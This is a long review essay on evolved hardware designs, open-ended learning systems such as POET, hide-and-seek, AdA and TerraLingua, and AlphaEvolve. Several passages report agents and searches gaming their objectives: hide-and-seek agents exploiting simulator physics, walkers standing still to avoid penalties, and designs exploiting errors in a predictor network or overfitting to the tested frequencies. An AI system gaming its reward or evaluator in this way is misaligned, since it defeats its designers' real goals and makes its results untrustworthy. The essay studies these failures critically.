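In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) describes evolving a circuit that tells apart two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire, and confined the circuit to a 100-cell corner. The output had to hold steady at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had no clock or outside parts to time the tones with. A cell reacts in under five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, so many people thought the task impossible.

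A string of 1,800 bits set the chip's wiring. An evolutionary algorithm bred populations of 50 strings for 5,000 generations, loading each string onto the real chip and playing it five bursts of each tone. The score was roughly the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. An earlier score, which only checked whether the output was above or below the chip's threshold for a logical 1, had failed, presumably because it gave early candidates no credit for small improvements, as when Lenski's populations got energy only for EQU. The graded score worked even though the best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

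Thompson could only partly explain the result. He found that 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them at a constant value. He suspected that they affected the circuit through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells.

The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that had occurred during evolution, when the chip's case was at around 31°C. Thompson then heated the case to 43.0°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At both temperatures, the output was wrong a small fraction of the time.

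When Thompson moved the final population to a different corner of the same chip, the score of the previously fittest circuit fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit did depend on the particular silicon under it, but the loss in performance was small and easy to reverse. Accounts of the experiment usually say that the circuit worked only on its own chip. Thompson did expect it to fail on another one, but the test he reported used the same chip.

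As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. He described the task as a first step, not an application. Some 25 years later, Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* reported that evolved hardware had apparently still not found mainstream use. Engineers do, however, now use the small differences between nominally identical chips to identify individual chips.

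### An antenna that flew

Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across. Each candidate was a short program with instructions such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". The computer followed the instructions to build a virtual antenna, and a simulator calculated its properties. The score combined the antenna's gain, which is how strongly it transmits in each direction, with a measure of how much power it reflects back to the transmitter.

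The first antenna design had four identical arms and met the requirements. During its flight-qualification tests, the mission moved to a much lower orbit, which required some signal straight up, where a four-armed antenna of this kind sends none. Linden and colleagues switched to a single arm and adjusted the score used to rate designs. They also ruled out branching wires, because they had struggled to build those precisely enough. Within a month they had a new prototype, which looked like a bent paper clip. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes two evolutionary algorithms used on the problem, which encoded and scored antennas differently.

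Tests in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes confirmed that the new antenna met the requirements, and the satellites launched with it on 22 March 2006. Linden and colleagues call the antenna the first computer-evolved hardware in space. A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission, so they could compare the two designs on a mock-up of the satellite, which carries one antenna on top and one underneath.

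| Antennas on the mock-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two conventional | 38% |
| One conventional, one evolved | 80% |
| Two evolved | 93% |

The evolved antenna also took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the conventional one, and it needed no phasing circuit. This is good evidence for the claim about usefulness, but the baseline is a single human design, and a better engineer might have matched the evolved one. Also, the radiation patterns that Linden and colleagues print from the mock-up are for a different evolved antenna from the one that flew.

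### MAP-Elites and the damaged robot

Thompson's population happened to include a circuit that suited the new corner of the chip. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, built up such a stock of alternatives on purpose, so that a robot with a broken leg could find another way to walk. They used MAP-Elites, a quality diversity method that works as follows:

1. Choose some features in which solutions should differ and divide each into a few levels. Every combination of levels is one cell of a grid.
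2. Test some random solutions and put each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. Pick a stored solution at random and make a randomly altered copy.
4. Test the copy and find its cell, which may not be its parent's.
5. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the current occupant, which it then replaces. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 3.

A hypothetical grid for a walking robot could sort gaits by two features, the share of time the left legs touch the ground and the share of time the right legs do. Each cell would hold the fastest gait found so far for that combination, with its speed in metres per second.

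| | Left legs 0% | Left legs 50% | Left legs 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right legs 0%** | empty | empty | 0.08 |
| **Right legs 50%** | empty | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| **Right legs 100%** | 0.05 | empty | 0.02 |

Suppose that the program now makes three altered copies:

| Speed of parent | Where the copy lands | Speed of copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Left 50%, right 50% | 0.17 | Discarded, since the cell holds a faster gait |
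| 0.12 | Left 50%, right 100% | 0.06 | Stored, since the cell is empty |
| 0.02 | Left 50%, right 50% | 0.24 | Replaces the gait with speed 0.20 |

The slowest gait in the grid has produced the fastest. A search that selected only for speed would probably have thrown that parent away.

Cully and colleagues used a six-legged robot whose gait was controlled by 36 numbers. They sorted gaits into a grid by the share of time each leg touched the ground. With five levels per leg, the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated trials, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, about 13,000 cells contained a gait.

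One of those cells was for gaits in which no foot touches the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team had assumed that it would stay empty, but the search filled it with a gait in which the simulated robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. A search for speed alone would have been unlikely to keep such a gait, but the grid reserved a place for it.

The second stage takes place on the real robot after it has been hurt, without any diagnosis of the damage:

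1. The program starts with each gait's simulated speed as its prediction μ, along with an uncertainty σ.
2. The robot tries the gait with the highest μ + κσ, where κ is a small number (0.05 here) that sets how much the program favours uncertain gaits.
3. The program corrects its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser degree, for similar gaits.
4. It stops when some tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait.

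For example, ignoring uncertainty, a robot might have three gaits with predicted speeds of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.22. The first two rely on a leg that is now broken. The robot tries the first gait and reaches only 0.05, so the program lowers its prediction for the second, which is similar, to perhaps 0.10. The robot then tries the third gait, reaches 0.21, and stops after two trials.

Cully and colleagues ran this 240 times on the physical robot. The table compares the median speed it reached with that of a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second.

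| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

When damaged, the robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds to adapt. The 95th percentile was 134 seconds, slightly longer than the advertised two minutes. These were laboratory tests, and the method can only choose among gaits that are in the map. A robotic arm tested with 14 kinds of damage always reached the target with 12 of them, but only 60% and 80% of the time with the other two, because the positions that would have worked were outside the map.

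The choice of features for the behaviour description, which was a weak point of novelty search, mattered little here. When Cully and colleagues picked six features at random from a list of 63, the robot recovered about as well, although somebody still had to write the list.

The comparison with other search methods is less convincing. In simulation, a standard optimiser that worked directly on the 36 numbers failed to find a working gait, but it didn't have the benefit of the 40 million simulated trials used to build the map. A fairer test would use those trials for an ordinary search for speed, store the 13,000 fastest gaits it found, and see whether a damaged robot could recover with them. I suspect many of those gaits would be near-copies that fail together, but the experiment doesn't show this.

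### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals in phones, car radar and satellites. Designers usually adjust a standard template. *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design*, the abstract of a 2026 IEEE IMS conference talk, argues that there is no reason to think this gives the best possible result. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University starts from the desired performance instead. In a method that Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues published in December 2024, an evolutionary algorithm varies the layout and a neural network predicts how each version will behave, much faster than a full electromagnetic simulation would.

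A layout may score well only because the network evaluating it is wrong, which is the kind of exploit that Punch's search found in the physicists' carbon model. The group therefore had some of the designs manufactured and measured them. According to Electronics For You, the layouts matched and sometimes outperformed the work of experienced engineers. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Sengupta, makes the stronger claim that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Both could be true if the stronger claim is about the best prototypes.

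Sengupta told The Engineer that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". Engineers can still calculate what a layout that resembles a QR code will do, because the ordinary equations of electromagnetism apply to it as much as to any other. But they lack an account of which part does what, so it is hard to know what to change when something goes wrong.

The chips are prototypes so far. SciTechDaily quotes the group as saying it is moving on to more complicated systems, and Princeton University (2025) announced that it would lead a US effort to use AI in designing wireless chips. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) reports that a second group, at the University of Southern California, won a best-paper award in 2025 for power amplifiers designed by algorithm. The award suggests that specialists take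 the performance seriously, but it is not evidence of commercial use.

### Detectors that exist only in simulation

Gravitational waves stretch and squeeze space by tiny amounts. The LIGO observatory detects them by sending laser light along two four-kilometre arms and comparing the beams when they return. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better arrangements of the lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. They optimised for sensitivity over a chosen range of frequencies and penalised laser power that would damage the parts.

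Even ten optical elements can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, too many to try one by one. Krenn and colleagues instead started from a large grid of beam splitters and mirrors with up to several hundred adjustable numbers. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the program can turn one arrangement into another by changing the numbers gradually. Their search program, Urania, ran about 1,000 optimisations in parallel. It drew starting points from a shared pool, favouring the better ones, and added a little noise to escape local optima. The pool sometimes included designs found for a different frequency range, so the solution to one problem could serve as a stepping stone to another.

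Krenn and colleagues compared Urania's designs with an unusually fair baseline. They took Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors, and optimised more than 50 of its settings for each frequency range, so a design needed a better arrangement to beat it, not just better settings. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, Urania had found at least 50 designs that did. For observing the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, the best one was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager. The number of events a detector can observe grows with the volume of space it covers, which is proportional to the cube of its sensitivity, so this design could observe nearly 70 times as many (4.1³).

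These designs exist only in simulation, and two problems show why that matters. The program calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies within each range, because with fewer it produced designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly the frequencies tested. The main comparisons also left out thermal noise, the random jiggling of the mirrors' coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated this noise for the designs with very short cavities between mirrors, it was unacceptably high, so they lengthened the cavities and optimised again. They say that thermal noise, light losses and control of the instrument all need more study.

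The researchers do understand some of the designs. They stripped three of them down to the essential parts and connected these to known physics, although simplifying the least intuitive one halved its sensitivity. Most of the designs they examined feed laser light into each arm from the side, instead of splitting one beam at the corner. In one design, this allows two 36-watt lasers to replace a single 152-watt one. Such an idea can be useful even if nobody builds the detector it came from.

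### When an unexpected design can be used

Thompson gave the most general argument for designs like these. People design complicated systems by splitting them into parts they can understand separately and restricting how the parts interact. This makes the work manageable but excludes most of what the materials could do. A search that measures only the output can use effects that engineers consider a nuisance, such as coupling between unconnected cells.

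The same freedom worries critics, because a search can produce a design that relies on a warm laboratory or an error in a simulator. The people who formally approve designs for use may then have to trust tests alone. ZME Science (2025) also warns that errors may be harder to trace and fix in AI-designed chips than in human-designed ones, and that engineers who depend on AI may lose the skills to step in.

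The five designs give each side something to point to.

| Design | What the search tried to raise | Most realistic check | Does anyone understand it? | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone circuit | Voltage difference between two tones | Real chip, at several temperatures | In part | No |
| ST5 antenna | Gain, with little reflected power | Radio test chamber, then space | Its behaviour, from measurements | Flew in 2006 |
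| Robot gaits | Speed, for each pattern of foot contact | Damaged physical robot | Not needed for recovery | Laboratory only |
| Radio chips | Match to performance targets | Manufactured prototypes | Not how each part contributes | Prototypes |
| Wave detectors | Sensitivity, with penalties | Simulation | Three in detail | Not built |

How much testing it takes to trust a design without understanding it depends partly on how rare its failures must be. If a design fails in a share p of the situations it will meet, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. So 300 tests without a failure are fairly good evidence that a design fails less than 1% of the time, but similar evidence that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million tests. This holds only if the tests resemble the situations of use. Thompson's circuit could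 have passed any number of tests at 31°C and still have failed at a lower temperature.

The optimists are therefore right about parts whose requirements can be fully specified and tested on the finished object under the conditions it will face, provided an occasional failure is tolerable. The antenna fits this description well. Its requirements concerned the signal, which the test chamber measured, so nobody had to explain its bends. The robot fits instead because it runs its own tests after being damaged, so it depends less on anyone having foreseen the damage.

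The critics are right about designs that can be evaluated only in simulation, designs whose copies will differ in ways the search did not cover, and designs whose required failure rate is too low to verify with an affordable number of tests. Someone has to know why such a design works before relying on it. A detector with kilometre-long arms is an example, since building one just to test the design would be prohibitively expensive.

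Maintenance depends mostly on how hard it is to start again. When the satellites' orbit changed, Linden and colleagues changed the score and ran the search again instead of modifying the old antenna, and they had a new one within a month. This answers the critics well for a small piece of wire, but poorly for a part deep inside a larger product, where replacing it means recertifying everything around it. Designs that people can read are an intermediate case, which helps explain why code from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, could go into industrial use.

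These cases are much weaker evidence for open-ended exploration than for the usefulness of unexpected designs. All five searches had a fixed objective, and Krenn and colleagues say their approach needs a well-defined objective, a huge space of possibilities, and a reliable, reasonably fast simulator. Four of the five searches produced designs that surprised specialists without any reward for being different. Only MAP-Elites deliberately kept variety, and it did so for a specific purpose. The best gait for a healthy robot was no longer the best once a leg had broken, and nobody could know beforehand which leg would break.

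## Agents trained on generated worlds and opponents

Engineers set the problem in all five of those design searches, and each search could stop once it found a good enough answer. Stanley and colleagues had argued that a fully open-ended system must also produce new problems, as trees did for giraffes. Machine learning researchers have tried this mainly by generating new worlds for an agent to learn in and by training agents against opponents that keep improving.

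### How POET makes its own obstacle courses

The clearest example of the first approach is *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019). The agent is a simulated two-legged walker, and the worlds are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or straining its motors, and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

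POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats these steps:

1. Take courses whose walkers score at least 200 and make randomly altered copies, for example with slightly wider gaps.
2. Test each new course with a copy of the walker from the course it came from. Discard the course if the walker scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
3. Admit the remaining courses that differ most from earlier ones, each with its own walker. When there are more than 20 active courses, retire the oldest.
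4. Train every walker on its own course.
5. At intervals, try every walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, either at once or after one step of training, a copy of the visitor replaces the resident.

The last step matters because progress on one course can come from training on another, even a harder one. In one run, a walker learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. POET moved a copy of it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling but eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then tried this copy on the flat ground, where it replaced the crouching walker and scored 349 after further training. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of further training on its own.

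### Whether the walkers needed POET

Wang and colleagues ran three controls to find out whether simpler training could do as well.

- *Direct training.* They trained new walkers from scratch on five of the courses that POET had solved, using the same learning algorithm. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below 230. The walkers tended to go as far as the first dangerous obstacle and stop, since standing still avoids the penalty for falling.
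- *A planned curriculum.* They started a walker on flat ground and raised the difficulty step by step towards a chosen course. This often worked for the easiest class of target but not for the two harder ones.
- *POET without transfers.* They ran the whole system again without step 5, and it solved no courses in the hardest class. Courses in that class had gaps at least twice as wide, and ground at least 4.5 times as rough, as a standard benchmark.

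In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) repeated the first two controls with a second learning algorithm and a smoother curriculum that gradually raised the ground from flat to full height. These controls solved courses from early in POET's runs but did much worse on later ones.

This is good evidence for the claim about methods, but the first two controls favour POET. The researchers took the targets from courses POET had already solved, so POET never had to solve a course somebody else had picked. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target. Woolley and Stanley's experiment with Picbreeder images had the same imbalance. In the 2019 study, the budget for the planned curriculum also covered only the training along each target's line of ancestors, not the branches that didn't contribute. A fairer test would use courses drawn by an outsider and give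 each method POET's entire budget.

The run without transfers is more convincing, because both versions of POET could generate their own courses. It shows that exchanging solutions between varied problems helps, but not that dropping the objective does, since every walker was trained to raise the same score throughout. *TerraLingua* also makes this second point about POET.

### Hide-and-seek

Opponents can also supply new problems. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if any were seen, and the seekers got the opposite. The hiders had time to prepare at the start of each game. Neither team received any direct reward for using the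 boxes or ramps.

| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
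| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Seekers could ride boxes because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and gripped it could drag it across the floor. Some hiders also ran out of the play area behind a shield of boxes. Both are exploits like those in the digital evolution stories, but box riding was also a stepping stone, because the hiders had to counter it. Whether box riding counts as a valid strategy depends on what the designer wanted. It let the seekers see the hiders, but it would be useless to a real robot.

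Baker and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in, which resembles novelty search. This worked when a situation was defined only by the positions of the boxes. When it included everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less. Irrelevant numbers in behaviour descriptions caused the same problem for novelty search. Competition avoided this problem because nobody had to specify which differences mattered, but somebody still had to put boxes and ramps in the world and vary the layout from game to game. With less variation, fewer strategies appeared.

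The skills didn't carry over well to other tasks. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than others on three of five tests. But on a test of building a shelter around an object, they learned a little more slowly than agents with no previous training, even though hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. A long series of new strategies in one game is therefore weak evidence of general ability.

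### AlphaGo and the changing opponent

AlphaGo began by imitating human games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. According to its model of human play, a person had about a one in ten thousand chance of playing Move 37, its surprise move against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo chose it anyway because its search favoured moves that seemed likely to win.

Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo open-ended because it kept producing players that could beat even experts who had learned from its earlier play. But Wang and colleagues argue in the first POET paper that no amount of competition at a fixed task like Go will produce an AI that can write poetry or invent mathematics, and that the tasks themselves have to change.

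In ordinary optimisation, a player trains against a fixed opponent until it nearly always wins, after which it has little left to learn. In self-play, the scoring rule stays the same, but the improved player also becomes the new opponent. Its chance of winning therefore falls back to about 50%, and it has something to learn again.

Self-play is therefore still optimisation, with an opponent that provides a series of intermediate challenges. Go is also a finite game, so a perfect strategy exists, and a player that found it would have nothing left to discover. Humans are so far from perfect play that they may never notice this limit. AlphaGo counts against the view that a system has to give up its objective to find something new. It provides little evidence about whether open-ended exploration is required, because it was superhuman at only one game.

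### XLand and AdA

DeepMind's XLand varies the goals as well as the worlds and opponents. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), a task combines a game, a world to play it in, and any co-players. A second version added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a new object when they come close to each other. Some of these rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment.

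DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent called AdA on this version of XLand. They combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games into a pool of 25 billion tasks, a tiny fraction of the more than 10⁴⁰ possible. AdA gets several attempts at each task and keeps the earlier ones in memory. Its network doesn't change during testing, so any improvement between attempts comes from that memory.

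Most tasks in such a pool are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The team's best method keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best score it could have achieved. Mastered tasks and impossible tasks both have no regret, so the method filters out both kinds, roughly as POET's upper and lower limits do. AdA did much better with this method than with tasks drawn at random from the same pool. This fair comparison shows that the choice of tasks matters, although the method selects them for their room for improvement rather than their novelty.

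*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) extends the idea to competitive games with MAESTRO, a method that keeps a separate set of high-regret worlds for each opponent. An opponent that is easy to beat in most worlds may be very hard to beat in one, and a system that chose worlds and opponents separately could miss that combination.

The Adaptive Agents Team compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks that were not in its training pool. Both improved with repeated attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as fast as the human players. The claim that AdA adapts as quickly as humans is based on this result, which applies only to the kind of world AdA had practised in for 100 billion steps. The people also complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. One task that people could solve and AdA couldn't required using one object as a tool to move another. That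 situation is extremely rare in XLand, so AdA seems to have adapted quickly only to problems similar to those it had trained on.

### Letting a language model decide what is interesting

Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, made a much more ambitious proposal in 2019. In the usual approach to AI, he wrote, researchers invent the parts of an intelligent system and then try to fit them together. His *AI-generating algorithms* would instead automate the design of the network, the design of its learning algorithm, and the creation of the worlds it learns in. POET is an attempt at the third.

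The main argument for the proposal is that evolution produced human intelligence in this way. That shows the approach can work, but not that it is feasible with the computing power available. A single run of the 2020 version of POET used 750 processor cores for about 12 days and produced only simulated walkers. Clune suggested that his approach might be the fastest way to general AI, not that it is the only way.

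A system that invents its own tasks also tends to produce many trivial ones. Crossing a gap one centimetre wider than the last is new and learnable, but uninteresting. OMNI, which Clune and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to filter out such tasks. The model receives a list of tasks the agent can already do and selects which of the others would be interesting to learn next. The agent then trains on the interesting tasks where it is making progress. In OMNI-EPIC, from 2024, a language model writes new worlds as program code, including the test for success, so the tasks no longer have to come from a designer's list.

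Hughes and colleagues like this approach because language models have learned a lot about what people find interesting. But it makes the model part of the evaluator, and a model's tests for success can have loopholes, just as human-written ones can. Its judgements of what is interesting may also be narrower than those of a crowd of people, as they were when Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's visitors with AI models. *TerraLingua* also objects that when a model's judgements steer a system, it becomes hard to tell what the system would have produced without them.

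### A world where the agents write things down

*TerraLingua* uses a judge that plays no part in the simulation. Its world is a grid that starts with 20 agents, all driven by the same language model. They have to find food, live for at most 100 time steps, and can reproduce, send messages and leave written notes that outlast them. They have no assigned task. The judge, a different language model, reads the records afterwards, scores each note for novelty, and infers which earlier notes it drew on.

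Each version of the world had five runs of up to 3,000 steps. In the standard version, agents turned early proposals for cooperation into a detailed plan for sharing energy, and some wrote commands that others answered with manifestos for independence. The longest chain of notes building on one another averaged 175 links. Chains stayed short when agents could write notes but not read them, even though those populations lasted longer (2,251 steps on average, compared with 1,671). This ablation shows that the long chains depended on agents being able to read the archive.

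In another version, the agents were told to be creative. They wrote almost twice as many notes each, but they neglected to look for food, and the population died out after 108 steps on average. Asking directly for novelty was therefore a poor way to sustain it, as Stanley and Lehman might have predicted for any other objective.

Unlike POET and AdA, *TerraLingua* has a world whose contents are not limited to obstacles or objects that a designer listed, since agents can write anything in a note. But more than 99% of the notes in the standard version scored low or zero for novelty. The agents' language model was also presumably trained on text about wikis, constitutions and manifestos, so some of the apparent inventions may come from its training data. The notes can't change the physical rules of the world or the model behind the agents.

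### What happens when the world runs out

The most common objection to all these systems is that they stop producing anything new once they have exhausted their world.

| System | What changed | What stayed the same | Where novelty stopped or slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET (2019) | Sizes of a few kinds of obstacle | The walker's body and the reward | After about 20,000 iterations |
| Enhanced POET (2020) | Ground of any shape | The walker's body and the reward | Slightly slower after 30,000 iterations, still going at 60,000 |
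| Hide-and-seek | The opponents' strategies | Objects, physics and reward | After six strategies |
| AdA | Worlds, rules and goals | The task pool and the size of the network | After about a month, according to Hughes and colleagues |
| *TerraLingua* | The population and its notes | The language model and the physics | Not known, as runs had a limit of 3,000 steps |

Defenders reply that the fault lies in the worlds and that richer ones will move the limit. Enhanced POET is the best test of this reply. It draws the ground with the kind of network that Picbreeder used for its pictures, which can in principle produce any landscape. The old measure of novelty compared features such as gap width, so it no longer worked. Wang and colleagues replaced it with one that asks whether a course ranks the existing walkers in a new order. With invented scores for three walkers:

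| Course | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 290 | 260 | 180 | A, B, C |
| Slightly rough ground | 270 | 230 | 150 | A, B, C |
| High stumps | 60 | 90 | 220 | C, B, A |

By this measure, the slightly rough course is no different from flat ground, because the walkers rank in the same order on both. The stumps reverse the order, so they count as a new kind of challenge. Nobody has to list the features that matter, which partly solves the problem of choosing a behaviour description.

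Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far and that POET later solved. The count kept rising for the new version of POET but levelled off for the original. The new version also had a different rule for transfers, but neither that rule nor the new measure of novelty widened the range of courses when tested on the old kind of terrain. The richer terrain therefore probably made the difference, as the defenders would predict. AdA's results are consistent with this, since it scored higher with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with a pool of 200 million, especially when its network was larger.

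A richer world can still limit progress, however. Wang and colleagues call their algorithm "arguably unbounded", but they expect it to eventually run out of courses that the walker could physically cross. New courses also appeared more slowly as they got harder, because each took longer to learn, so computing power can run out before a richer world stops producing new challenges. The world's simplicity can also be blamed for any plateau unless someone builds a richer world and tries again.

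A system that runs for a month and then stops can still find useful solutions that other methods miss. The plateau is a bigger problem for the claim about requirements, since none of these systems has come close to making discoveries well beyond what people know.

Hughes and colleagues suggest using learned simulators, models such as Genie and Sora that learn from video to predict what will happen next. These could generate far more varied and realistic worlds than anyone could program. But agents found errors even in the hand-written physics of hide-and-seek, and a learned simulator will probably contain more. Hughes and colleagues' own argument against relying on fixed training data also applies to a simulator trained on a fixed set of videos. Such a simulator would need a continuing supply of new real-world observations, which arrive only as fast as somebody can make them.

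## AlphaEvolve and the comparison with simple sampling

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write solutions to problems that people set, whereas OMNI-EPIC uses one to write new worlds for an agent. AlphaEvolve keeps an archive of varied programs, partly inspired by MAP-Elites, and has produced new mathematical results and faster software. In February 2026, researchers from Oxford University and the company Sakana AI tested how much such methods contribute by comparing a similar system with one that did little more than ask the model many times.

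### How a language model evolves programs

AlphaEvolve's method comes from FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from small language models. It found new solutions to a combinatorial puzzle called the cap set problem and better rules for packing items into bins. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples from larger models.

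One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to place 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. An obvious attempt is a five-by-five grid of circles with radius 0.1, which gives 2.5. A 26th circle of radius 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.041, fits in the gap between four of them and brings the sum to 2.541. The record before AlphaEvolve was 2.634.

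Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that would work on this problem as follows:

1. A person writes an evaluator and a first program, which can be as crude as the grid. The evaluator runs a program, checks that no circles overlap or cross the edge, and returns the sum of the radii.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from the archive, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
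3. It puts these programs, their scores and any advice from the user into a prompt.
4. A language model replies with an edit, which consists of passages to find in the parent and text to replace them with. The edit might replace the fixed grid with a routine that nudges circles at random and keeps the nudges that help.
5. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, and the evaluator scores the new program. Quick tests can come first, so that bad programs waste little time.
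6. The new program goes into the archive with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

In most of the mathematical work, AlphaEvolve evolves search programs. Each program receives the best construction found so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. A single slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials. Early programs tend to make large gains from a poor start, and later ones specialise in refining constructions that are already good.

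### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4×4 matrix as four 2×2 blocks allows his method to be applied twice, which takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method works for real and complex numbers and was the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. How the number of multiplications grows for very large matrices is a separate question.

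The program that found this method resulted from 15 mutations. Its evaluator measured the lowest number of multiplications reached and how many random starts reached it, so a program could score higher by becoming more reliable before it broke a record. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve beat the best known count for 14, matched it for 38 and did worse for two.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Some of the improvements are tiny, such as lowering a bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems that led to discoveries and advised on how to formulate them, so the success rate partly reflects their judgement.

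Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems.

| Task | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | Recent workloads that the search had not seen, then measurements across all the machines |
| Dividing up large matrix products when training Gemini | 23% faster on average, which cut training time by 1% | Matrix sizes kept out of the search |
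| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Removed unnecessary bits | Formal checks and the chip's designers |
| Attention, a core calculation in language models | 32% faster | Random inputs, then experts who confirmed it for all inputs |

Google has put the first two into use, and they are strong evidence for the claim about usefulness because both beat what they replaced and passed a check other than the score the search was optimizing. For the job scheduler, Google preferred AlphaEvolve to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug the code it produced. The circuit is weaker evidence, since other design software independently found the same redundancy.

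Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered, using matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Each removal made the results clearly worse over three runs. In the "no evolution" version, the model received the same initial program every time, so the worse results show that building on earlier programs helps. They didn't test whether variety in the archive also helps, because no version kept only the best program.

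### Sixty-seven problems and the help of experts

A larger study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), provides some evidence on variety. It tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures as well as the successes. AlphaEvolve found the best known solution in most cases and a better one in several. The researchers noticed that runs using only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one. The cheap model's ideas were generally poorer, but it may have suggested different approaches. This observation comes from their experience, not from a controlled test of the archive.

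Expert advice had more obvious effects. On one problem in number theory, AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the known bound of 2.6571 by itself, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers gave it code for a classical construction. On a problem about Nikodym sets, which are point sets in finite geometry, they told it only that a construction of a certain size was possible. It immediately found much better constructions and eventually reached that size.

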